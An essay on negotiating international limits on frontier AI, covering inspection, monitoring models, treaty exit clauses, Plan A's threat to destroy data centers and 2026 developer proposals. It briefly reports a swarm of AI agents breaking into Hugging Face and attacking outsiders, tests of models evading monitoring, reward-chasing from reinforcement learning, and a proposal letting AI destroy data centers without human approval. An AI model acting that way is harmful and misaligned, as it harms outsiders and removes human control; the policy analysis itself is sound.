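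When the United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling advanced chip-making machines to China, the Dutch government accepted the demand in principle and then wrote the details itself. It introduced its own licensing rules in 2023, and the next year it took over the licensing of two older types of machine that the United States had been controlling directly. It could do this because the United States had no other supplier.

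The United Arab Emirates had less leverage and accepted more of what Washington asked for. G42, its leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Accepting such terms works if the reward is large and arrives soon. The Emirates still depend on American export licenses, so Washington could make further demands.

The Dutch also learned that the other side can retaliate. In autumn 2025, their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, European carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. A country that expects such pressure can stockpile parts or arrange for its neighbors to share the loss.

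Open-weight models improve these countries' no-deal outcomes. If the United States cut off a country's access to the best American models, the country could download and run Chinese ones, which are only some months behind. It would still need chips to run them and people who could check them for security flaws.

Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, most countries would face a nearly final offer, since they would have to accept rules they could not change or risk import bans and sanctions. Such a country could accept inspections of its data centers but ask for a vote on amendments, or sign only if it were guaranteed access to computing power. It would have the most influence before the treaty took effect, while the two leading powers still needed its cooperation to keep chips and researchers from moving to places outside the agreement.

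## Writing terms on verification, duration and exit

Once two countries agree on a limit, each still needs a way to verify that the other is keeping it. Problems with verification can prevent a deal that both would otherwise prefer. Either country can cheat if inspectors see too little, but inspections that reveal a great deal may cost too much or expose secrets that a rival could use. Negotiators also have to decide when the limit ends and what happens if a party wants to leave early.

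### The secrets that inspectors see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of cheating, the usual answer, does not fully explain why arms control is rare. A government can always prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors for its rival to notice cheating at once. If it cheated, the rival would be no worse off than without a deal. Otherwise, both would save the cost of arming. In their model, the two sides would always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a country was arming, however tempting it was to cheat.

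A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting what they learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose deterring cheating requires access to 60% of a country's military sites, but access to more than 40% would leave the country dangerously exposed. Then no level of access would work. If replacing some visits with sealed sensors made access to up to 70% safe, any level from 60% to 70% would work.

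Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

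Governments have had more success limiting weapons they could monitor from outside. The naval treaty of 1922 needed no inspectors, because spies could follow battleship construction. Aircraft were harder to limit, since a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. France insisted on inspections for air and land forces, but British officials feared that inspectors would discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down, and the talks failed.

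The 1987 missile treaty shows how better verification methods can help. The Americans first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much spending the fear of inspectors caused. Evangelista's account of the 1955 talks suggests that Washington sometimes preferred building up arms to a deal, even one that both sides would keep. Better sensors could not have changed that preference. Domestic uncertainty from a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's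 *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book.

### What an AI inspector would need to see

Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be most difficult for weapons that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, and at sites that hold other secrets. A cap on the number of very large data centers might need few inspectors, since their construction is visible to satellites. A compute threshold would need many more, because the same chips can train a banned model or serve ordinary customers. The records that show how the chips are being used could also reveal a company's training methods or an army's use of AI.

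It is hard to say whether China or the United States would have more to fear from inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are less risky for a state with a free press and civilian-owned facilities, which suggests that China would resist them more. But American companies are ahead, so their data centers probably contain more worth stealing.

A neutral inspectorate could report only whether each country was complying, but both governments would have to trust it, and the CIA's conduct in Iraq gives China a good reason not to. Technical devices might need less trust, but few are ready. Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the systems it relies on do not exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not begun or has fallen behind.

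Money may be a smaller obstacle. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's team estimates that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data center. Coe and Vaynman likewise treat the cost of inspections as negligible compared with the cost of arming.

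### How much monitoring a deal needs

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that monitoring is expensive and asks how much of it a pause would need. A leader and a follower six months behind consider stopping all work on more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance.

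| What happens | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One advances and the other does not answer | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the one that waits |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

Gan builds these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4, and expects half of that control unless one side breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Survival with half the control is worth 3, so a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

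Suppose monitoring would expose a cheating country an average of *m* times a month, and its rival has a response window of *w* months in which to detect and answer the breach before it becomes decisive. The chance that the breach goes undetected throughout this window is *e*^(−*mw*). If the rival detects it in time, it restarts its own program, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater therefore gets 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it is caught, so its expected payoff is 1.0 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*).

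Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying if *e*^(−*mw*) is at most 1.5/2.2. This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.0319. At that minimum, a cheater has only a 32% chance of being caught in time. This is enough to deter it because successful cheating gains 0.7 over complying, while getting caught loses 1.5.

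Both countries will also refuse any monitoring level *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, because monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m* and pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing. At the start of the pause, any level between 0.0319 and 0.0556 would work. Both countries prefer the lowest, which gives each a payoff of about 1.64. The leader's right to make a final offer gives it little advantage here, since monitoring is the only term being negotiated and it lowers both countries' payoffs.

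This is a low standard for security, because an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching one would need about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

Racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed. A country that expects the other to cheat gets 1.0 from advancing and between 0.6 and 1.0 from pausing, depending on whether it detects the cheating in time. Good terms make it reasonable to comply if the other country does, but each still has to believe that the other will.

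### Why the response window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower is only six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan assumes that about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader. Copying closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. The follower closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

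The longer a pause lasts, the faster a follower that cheats could do research. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. After two years of full compliance, the follower has 16 times as much computing power and could do research four times as fast if it cheated. The leader is still as far ahead as before, but the follower could now catch up in 5.74 months.

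| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters cheating | Payoff to each country after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The countries will accept monitoring of at most 0.0556. At that level, deterrence needs a catch-up time of at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating with more monitoring, but each would get less than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither would agree to it.

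A fixed inspection standard would therefore become useless even if inspectors kept meeting it. Suppose the treaty promises to expose any breach within a year, and the follower starts cheating 12 months into the pause. Inspectors who discover this ten months later have met the standard, but the follower had already caught up 8.61 months after it started cheating. Negotiators could write a standard that tightens on set dates, or schedule an earlier restart.

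### What moves the date

Gan chose illustrative values for the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Whether each input moves that date earlier or later is more informative.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
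| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never supportable |
| Both commit to the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months. The limit at month 31.8 comes from the pause's end date, which is by then too close for a cheater to catch up first. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would need 13.79 months, more than they have on the first day. If inspections also exposed information that hurt the follower as much as paying for them did, it would lose twice as much and refuse from the start. Gan leaves this harm out of the model, although Coe and Vaynman consider it the main obstacle.

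Gan's assumption that a follower wins something decisive by passing a leader that has stopped is one of two that deserve more doubt than the rest. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the level of top human experts first, in month 39.6. The shrinking window is dangerous only if a country can use a temporary lead, for example to disarm its rival.

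Deterring cheating also depends on a believable threat that the leader would resume the race. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, double the 40% used in the model's payoffs. At 80%, the leader would do better to let the follower advance alone, so its threat is not believable and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research gradually lowers the risk, and the threat becomes believable at month 6.1. Cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

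### Ending or relaxing a limit

Fearon's work on long agreements suggests that the length of a pause affects the bargaining as well as the safety, and the parties will want to know what would end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them lists conditions under which the whole treaty has achieved its goal and ends. Most of their exit clauses cover a state that wants to leave before the goal is met.

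Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement setting a compute threshold, which they could raise in steps as AI became safer. A good condition for raising it would track the real danger, be easy to check, leave governments some freedom and have worked before. Finke rates no option highly on all four criteria.

| Way to relax or end the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
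|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Depends on the conditions | Depends on the conditions | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances | Low | Low | High | Medium |

A fixed term is the simplest way to set how long a limit lasts. The 2010 New START treaty on nuclear weapons had a term of ten years, and the United States and Russia extended it for another five years just days before it was due to expire. But a fixed term ends on a set date whether or not AI has become safe. Developers who expected a limit to lapse could also spend its last year preparing for a burst of development, and everyone with a stake in the outcome would know when to lobby.

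Safety conditions are closer to the purpose of the limit, but much harder to write. The parties might require a model that testers cannot trick into giving dangerous help. Finke describes an experiment in which testers attacked a protected system for 3,000 hours, and none of them broke it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the limit too early. A condition based on incidents is also unreliable. A lack of incidents under the limit is weak evidence about stronger systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

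The parties could instead appoint experts to decide when development is safe. Governments would then hand a very large economic decision to people who might weigh unemployment or military risk differently than they do. Finke prefers to let a new organization propose the conditions and leave the decision to the governments. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a partial model. Its members committed to research before they knew what cuts to make, and the cuts followed in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss, Finke would put the limits in place first and postpone only the rules for relaxing them.

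The full recommendation is for a five-year agreement, during which the new organization would draft conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The recommendation leaves a bargaining problem at the five-year mark. Suppose that by then another period of limits is worth 5 to the United States and 2 to China, while racing is worth 3 to each. If the limit lapses unless both renew it, China can refuse to renew until the United States gives it something worth at least 1. If the limit continues unless both lift it, China would have to offer the United States at least 2 to end it, which is more than the 1 China would gain, so the limit stays. Because the default rule determines which country has to compensate the other to get its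 way, negotiators would probably argue over it as hard as over the threshold. Finke's default favors whichever country is keener to resume racing.

Five years is also far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. The two are not directly comparable, because a compute threshold, unlike Gan's pause, allows some progress. But the gap suggests that a five-year agreement would need inspections that improve as computing power grows, or a limit on the chips themselves. If computing power stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling.

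### Leaving early

Many arms control treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and North Korea invoked one in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many members do not recognize its departure. A similar clause would make an AI treaty easier to sign, since a government that changed its mind would have a legal way out, but it would also let each government decide for itself whether events justified leaving.

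Finke would include a withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. That is short by historical standards. Members of the Washington Naval Treaty had to give two years' notice, and only about 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods as short as four months.

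In Gan's main example, a four-month notice period would be safe for at least the first two years, because even a follower that started work on the day it gave notice would not catch a leader that waited for the notice to run out. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up by the end of the first year. The treaty could deal with this by freeing the other members from the limit as soon as one of them gives notice.

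A stricter approach would make leaving nearly pointless. *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence would require a departing country to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The remaining members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. These terms would prevent a country from using withdrawal to start a race, but signing would mean accepting a nearly permanent obligation. Finke warns that states that feel trapped are more likely to break an agreement, especially if only their reputation holds them to it.

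### Plan A's threat to destroy computing power

Plan A relies on a physical threat as well as reputation. Its designers want to let computing power grow during the slowdown, which creates a severe form of the problem in Gan's model. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country one year from superintelligence when the deal began might be only one month away if the deal collapsed four years later. Each government would therefore need to be able to destroy the data centers that the other had built since signing.

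Plan A offers two methods and recommends using both. First, new chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Second, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each side could seize the other's data centers without attacking the other's homeland. The operators would probably destroy their own chips before a seizure, which would serve the same purpose. Kokotajlo is open to other host countries and thinks several would want the influence that hosting would bring.

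Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that the threat would work. By its figures, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a breach would be too late, and the cheater could copy its new model elsewhere before losing its data centers.

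The victim of a breach might also decide not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects a counterattack. Here the victim would have to fear retaliation, because if it destroyed the cheater's data centers, the cheater might destroy the victim's in return. Suppose the victim would lose 8 points from retaliation and 20 from an unchecked breakout that ended in disaster. It would act only if it put the chance of disaster above 40%. If its economy came to depend on AI so heavily that it would lose 15 points from retaliation, that threshold would rise to 75%. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Forethought estimates that if both countries' data centers were destroyed, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because the older chips that survived would be mostly American.

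Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be enormous and would grow, and he wants it high so that nobody threatens to destroy data centers over a tariff. If a country broke the deal and the others were not frightened enough to respond, he argues, the danger would probably be moderate, and the world would still have gained several years. This is persuasive only if governments judge the danger well, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is bad judgment by regulators. His threat does have one advantage over the one in Gan's model, because fear makes a government more willing to stop a race by force but less willing to resume one.

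Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would be very hard to reconcile with both governments' statements about keeping AI under human control. Forethought also suggests freezing chips and data centers while allowing slow progress in software. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative but pointed out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that extra computing power could make safer, less efficient designs practical. Forethought replies in effect that governments can add data centers later much more easily than they can tear them down. But a freeze would preserve the American advantage in chips, so China might refuse it for the same reason it would refuse a frozen lead.

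### Disputes short of destruction

Most disagreements would be over less clear-cut cases than a secret race. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Such AI would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators approve of it, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. Governments in the scenario generally ban whatever most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe.

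The essay *AI 2040* faults the plan for lacking a dispute procedure, which leaves countries to settle disputes as they would without an agreement. A treaty is meant to narrow what they can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does for tariffs. The critic suspects the gap is deliberate, since any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would be unacceptable in Beijing.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. Until then, he said, governments could use ordinary tools of diplomacy, including tariffs and export controls, for disputes that did not justify destroying data centers. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence depends on radar that shows both sides when missiles are in the air. For AI, the equivalent warning would be a decision by a panel of quarrelsome experts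 that a line of research had become dangerous, so a government might expect its rival to use the threat for some other purpose.

A binding court is probably not a reliable way to settle disputes over AI limits. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A powerful country can disable a tribunal it dislikes, and it would have more reason to do so over frontier AI than over tariffs.

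A weaker procedure could still be acceptable to both. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty created a commission in which American and Soviet officials privately raised complaints about compliance, with no power to rule on them. The process was slow. The United States discovered a suspicious Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but Moscow did not admit until 1989 that it broke the treaty. An AI agreement with a response window of a few months would need deadlines, and probably a rule that a company must suspend disputed research while the officials talk. But under such a rule, either government could use complaints to hold up a rival's harmless work.

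## Developers and domestic approval

Even if two governments settled on inspections, a duration and an exit clause, the agreement could still fail because each would need to get the terms accepted at home. Frontier AI developers have a large influence on that acceptance because they would have to obey the limit and have information that negotiators need to write it.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

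In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game at two levels. At one level, negotiators look for terms that both governments prefer to no deal. At the other, each government seeks approval from whoever could block the deal at home, such as a legislature, an army or an industry. Putnam called the terms that could win this approval a country's win-set, and an agreement has to lie in the win-sets of both countries.

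In the waiting-period example, country A gains from any wait under six months and country B gains from any wait over two months. Suppose the negotiators have narrowed the choice to three options, and A's developers have persuaded its legislature to reject any wait longer than three months.

| Wait | Gain to A's government | Gain to B's government | A's legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 3 | Approves |
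| 4 months | 4 | 6 | Rejects |
| 5 months | 2 | 9 | Rejects |

Without the legislature, four months would be the natural compromise, because it gives the highest product of the two sides' gains (24, against 18 for each of the other options). With the legislature, only three months can succeed. B would rather have 3 points than nothing, so it accepts, and A gets 6 points instead of 4 because its negotiator has less freedom.

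B might doubt that A's legislature is so strict. If a rejection would end the talks, B gets either 6 points or nothing by insisting on four months, so it should insist only if it thinks approval is more likely than not. This gives A's negotiator a reason to exaggerate the opposition at home and B a reason to study A's legislators.

A deal can also fail because domestic groups accept only a narrow range of terms. Suppose B's security services, which would have to admit the inspectors, would block any wait under four months. None of the three options would then win approval in both countries, although both governments prefer all three to no deal. A might still get a deal by compensating its developers, for instance with government contracts. If the compensation reduced A's payoff by 1 point and secured approval of a four-month wait, A would end up with 3 points and B with 6.

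Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for when a government breaks an agreement because it cannot get the agreement approved. President Bill Clinton signed the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996, but it needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and in 1999 only 48 senators voted for it and 51 against. A president could avoid the two-thirds rule by asking Congress to approve an agreement through an ordinary law. A president could also sign an agreement without Congress, but a successor could cancel that kind of agreement more easily.

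Putnam also observed that dictatorships find it harder to claim that domestic opposition ties their hands. Chinese negotiators would probably get less leverage from such a claim than American ones, even if Chinese agencies and companies really objected.

Domestic groups can help a deal too. Putnam's main case was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels, and West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy that foreign governments were demanding, and the international bargain helped them win the argument at home. AI developers who want a slower pace but fear falling behind their competitors could use an agreement in the same way.

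### What developers and governments control

A developer knows how much computing power its models took to train and what it has built but not released. Inspectors would probably need its staff to explain what they saw in a data center. A developer can also slow down voluntarily or lobby against a law that would require it to. In August 2026, a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry collapsed after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned Trump, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* They objected that the body would entrench the three leading developers.

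Governments can restrict exports, choose what the state buys, investigate companies and set legal requirements. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that used little of this power. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for examining certain models up to 30 days before release, and did not authorize compulsory licensing (Infobae, *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial*, 2026). The US government has been more assertive with exports. When Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, the government took a 25% cut of the revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

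Chinese developers include large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them give away their best models, which makes it hard to earn money. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A limit on training would therefore put less revenue at risk in China, but it could end these companies' hopes of catching up.

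A trade of chips for safety would divide the industry in both countries, so neither government could treat its industry as a single group whose approval it needs. In the United States, Nvidia would gain customers, but Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, called the H200 decision a "major mistake" in January. In China, developers would welcome better chips, but Huawei has a reason to prefer that Nvidia, its foreign competitor, stay out of the market.

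### The July letter and Amodei's proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that 1,171 people had signed, according to its website. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI described the same problem in a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

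The statement's signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours. OpenAI replied that AI progress might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The blogger thezvi reproduced the reply in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

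None of the letter's signatories promised to slow down, and they disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. A negotiator could conclude from the letter that many of the people who would carry out a limit want the option of one, but it contains almost nothing about which limits they would accept.

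In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in mid-September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also concerned about the July break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. He thought a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout, but Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly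 reduce the danger.

The New Indian Express reports that the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. One level would limit how fast AI can improve itself, and Amodei cites the American-Soviet SALT agreements on nuclear arms as a model for it. The newspaper's columnist objects that satellites could count missiles but cannot measure that speed. Amodei seems to expect little beyond the first level. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes a CBS News interview in which he thought the only treaty the United States and China could probably sign was one against using AI to make biological weapons.

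Amodei also wants to deny China chips and chip-making equipment and to stop its companies from training on the outputs of American models. In Putnam's terms, this could widen support for a slowdown in Washington, where many officials fear losing the lead, but it makes one less attractive to Beijing. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Chinese leaders to act against Taiwan or the American AI effort before it is too late.

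The language might even be counterproductive at home. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times by the policy adviser Falcucci, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat. The study concerned the public, so officials might react differently.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and pacing more generally. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. This is a real proposal of the kind A and B are negotiating in the example. Amodei also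 supported safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the planned incident channel.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An agreement that required only a short wait could therefore lose votes from legislators who thought it too weak as well as from those who thought it too strict.

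### OpenAI's measure and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's leaders, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise them as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

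They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Pachocki had argued for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40%, and then to more than 45%.

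These small changes came with large gains in ability. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning.

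Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief scientist of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that the measure leaves out too much. After a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make it far more capable without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal capability index.

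| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan warned that developers could manipulate the measure. For instance, a company could leave out training text that resembles the test, so that its model would score worse and stay under the limit while being just as useful for other work. Kaplan also warned that a limit on the measure would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in harmful ways.

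Kaplan would combine several methods, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. He conceded part of OpenAI's case, because models with better initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down.

Microsoft's AI chief also had doubts, saying that different companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. To use such scores in a treaty, the two countries would need a shared test text that neither had trained on, and each country's inspectors would have to run it on the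 other's unreleased models.

Kaplan also revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Strategic Foresight Group's proposed band for testing and reporting starts at that figure, so it would have missed most of these models if it relied on training compute alone. Negotiators had no reliable way to know this until a developer told them. Developers could therefore greatly influence an agreement by choosing which figures to disclose. Anthropic's disclosure supports Kaplan's argument that limits on initial training are not enough.

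### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Critics of these proposals suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that protect it from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can afford compliance more easily than new ones. The New Indian Express adds that requiring certificates for models above a certain capability would tend to freeze companies in the ranking they held when the rule took effect.

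Amodei wants a law because he thinks nobody should trust self-regulation by technology companies as a complete solution. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he would let states pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the law. OpenAI argues that without shared standards, the more careful companies fall behind. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, replies that the leading companies can slow down whenever they like, and that liability already gives them a reason to prevent harm. But the agents in the July incident attacked outsiders, who had no contract with OpenAI and could only seek compensation afterwards.

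The charge of capture is stronger against some parts of Amodei's plan than against others. Certificates and audits would burden small companies most. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost it little, so it would have a commercial reason to support them even if it didn't care about safety. But a waiting period before using a much stronger model would first affect whichever company had the strongest model, and in late 2026 that was arguably Anthropic.

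Antitrust law is a separate obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it even if their motive is safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

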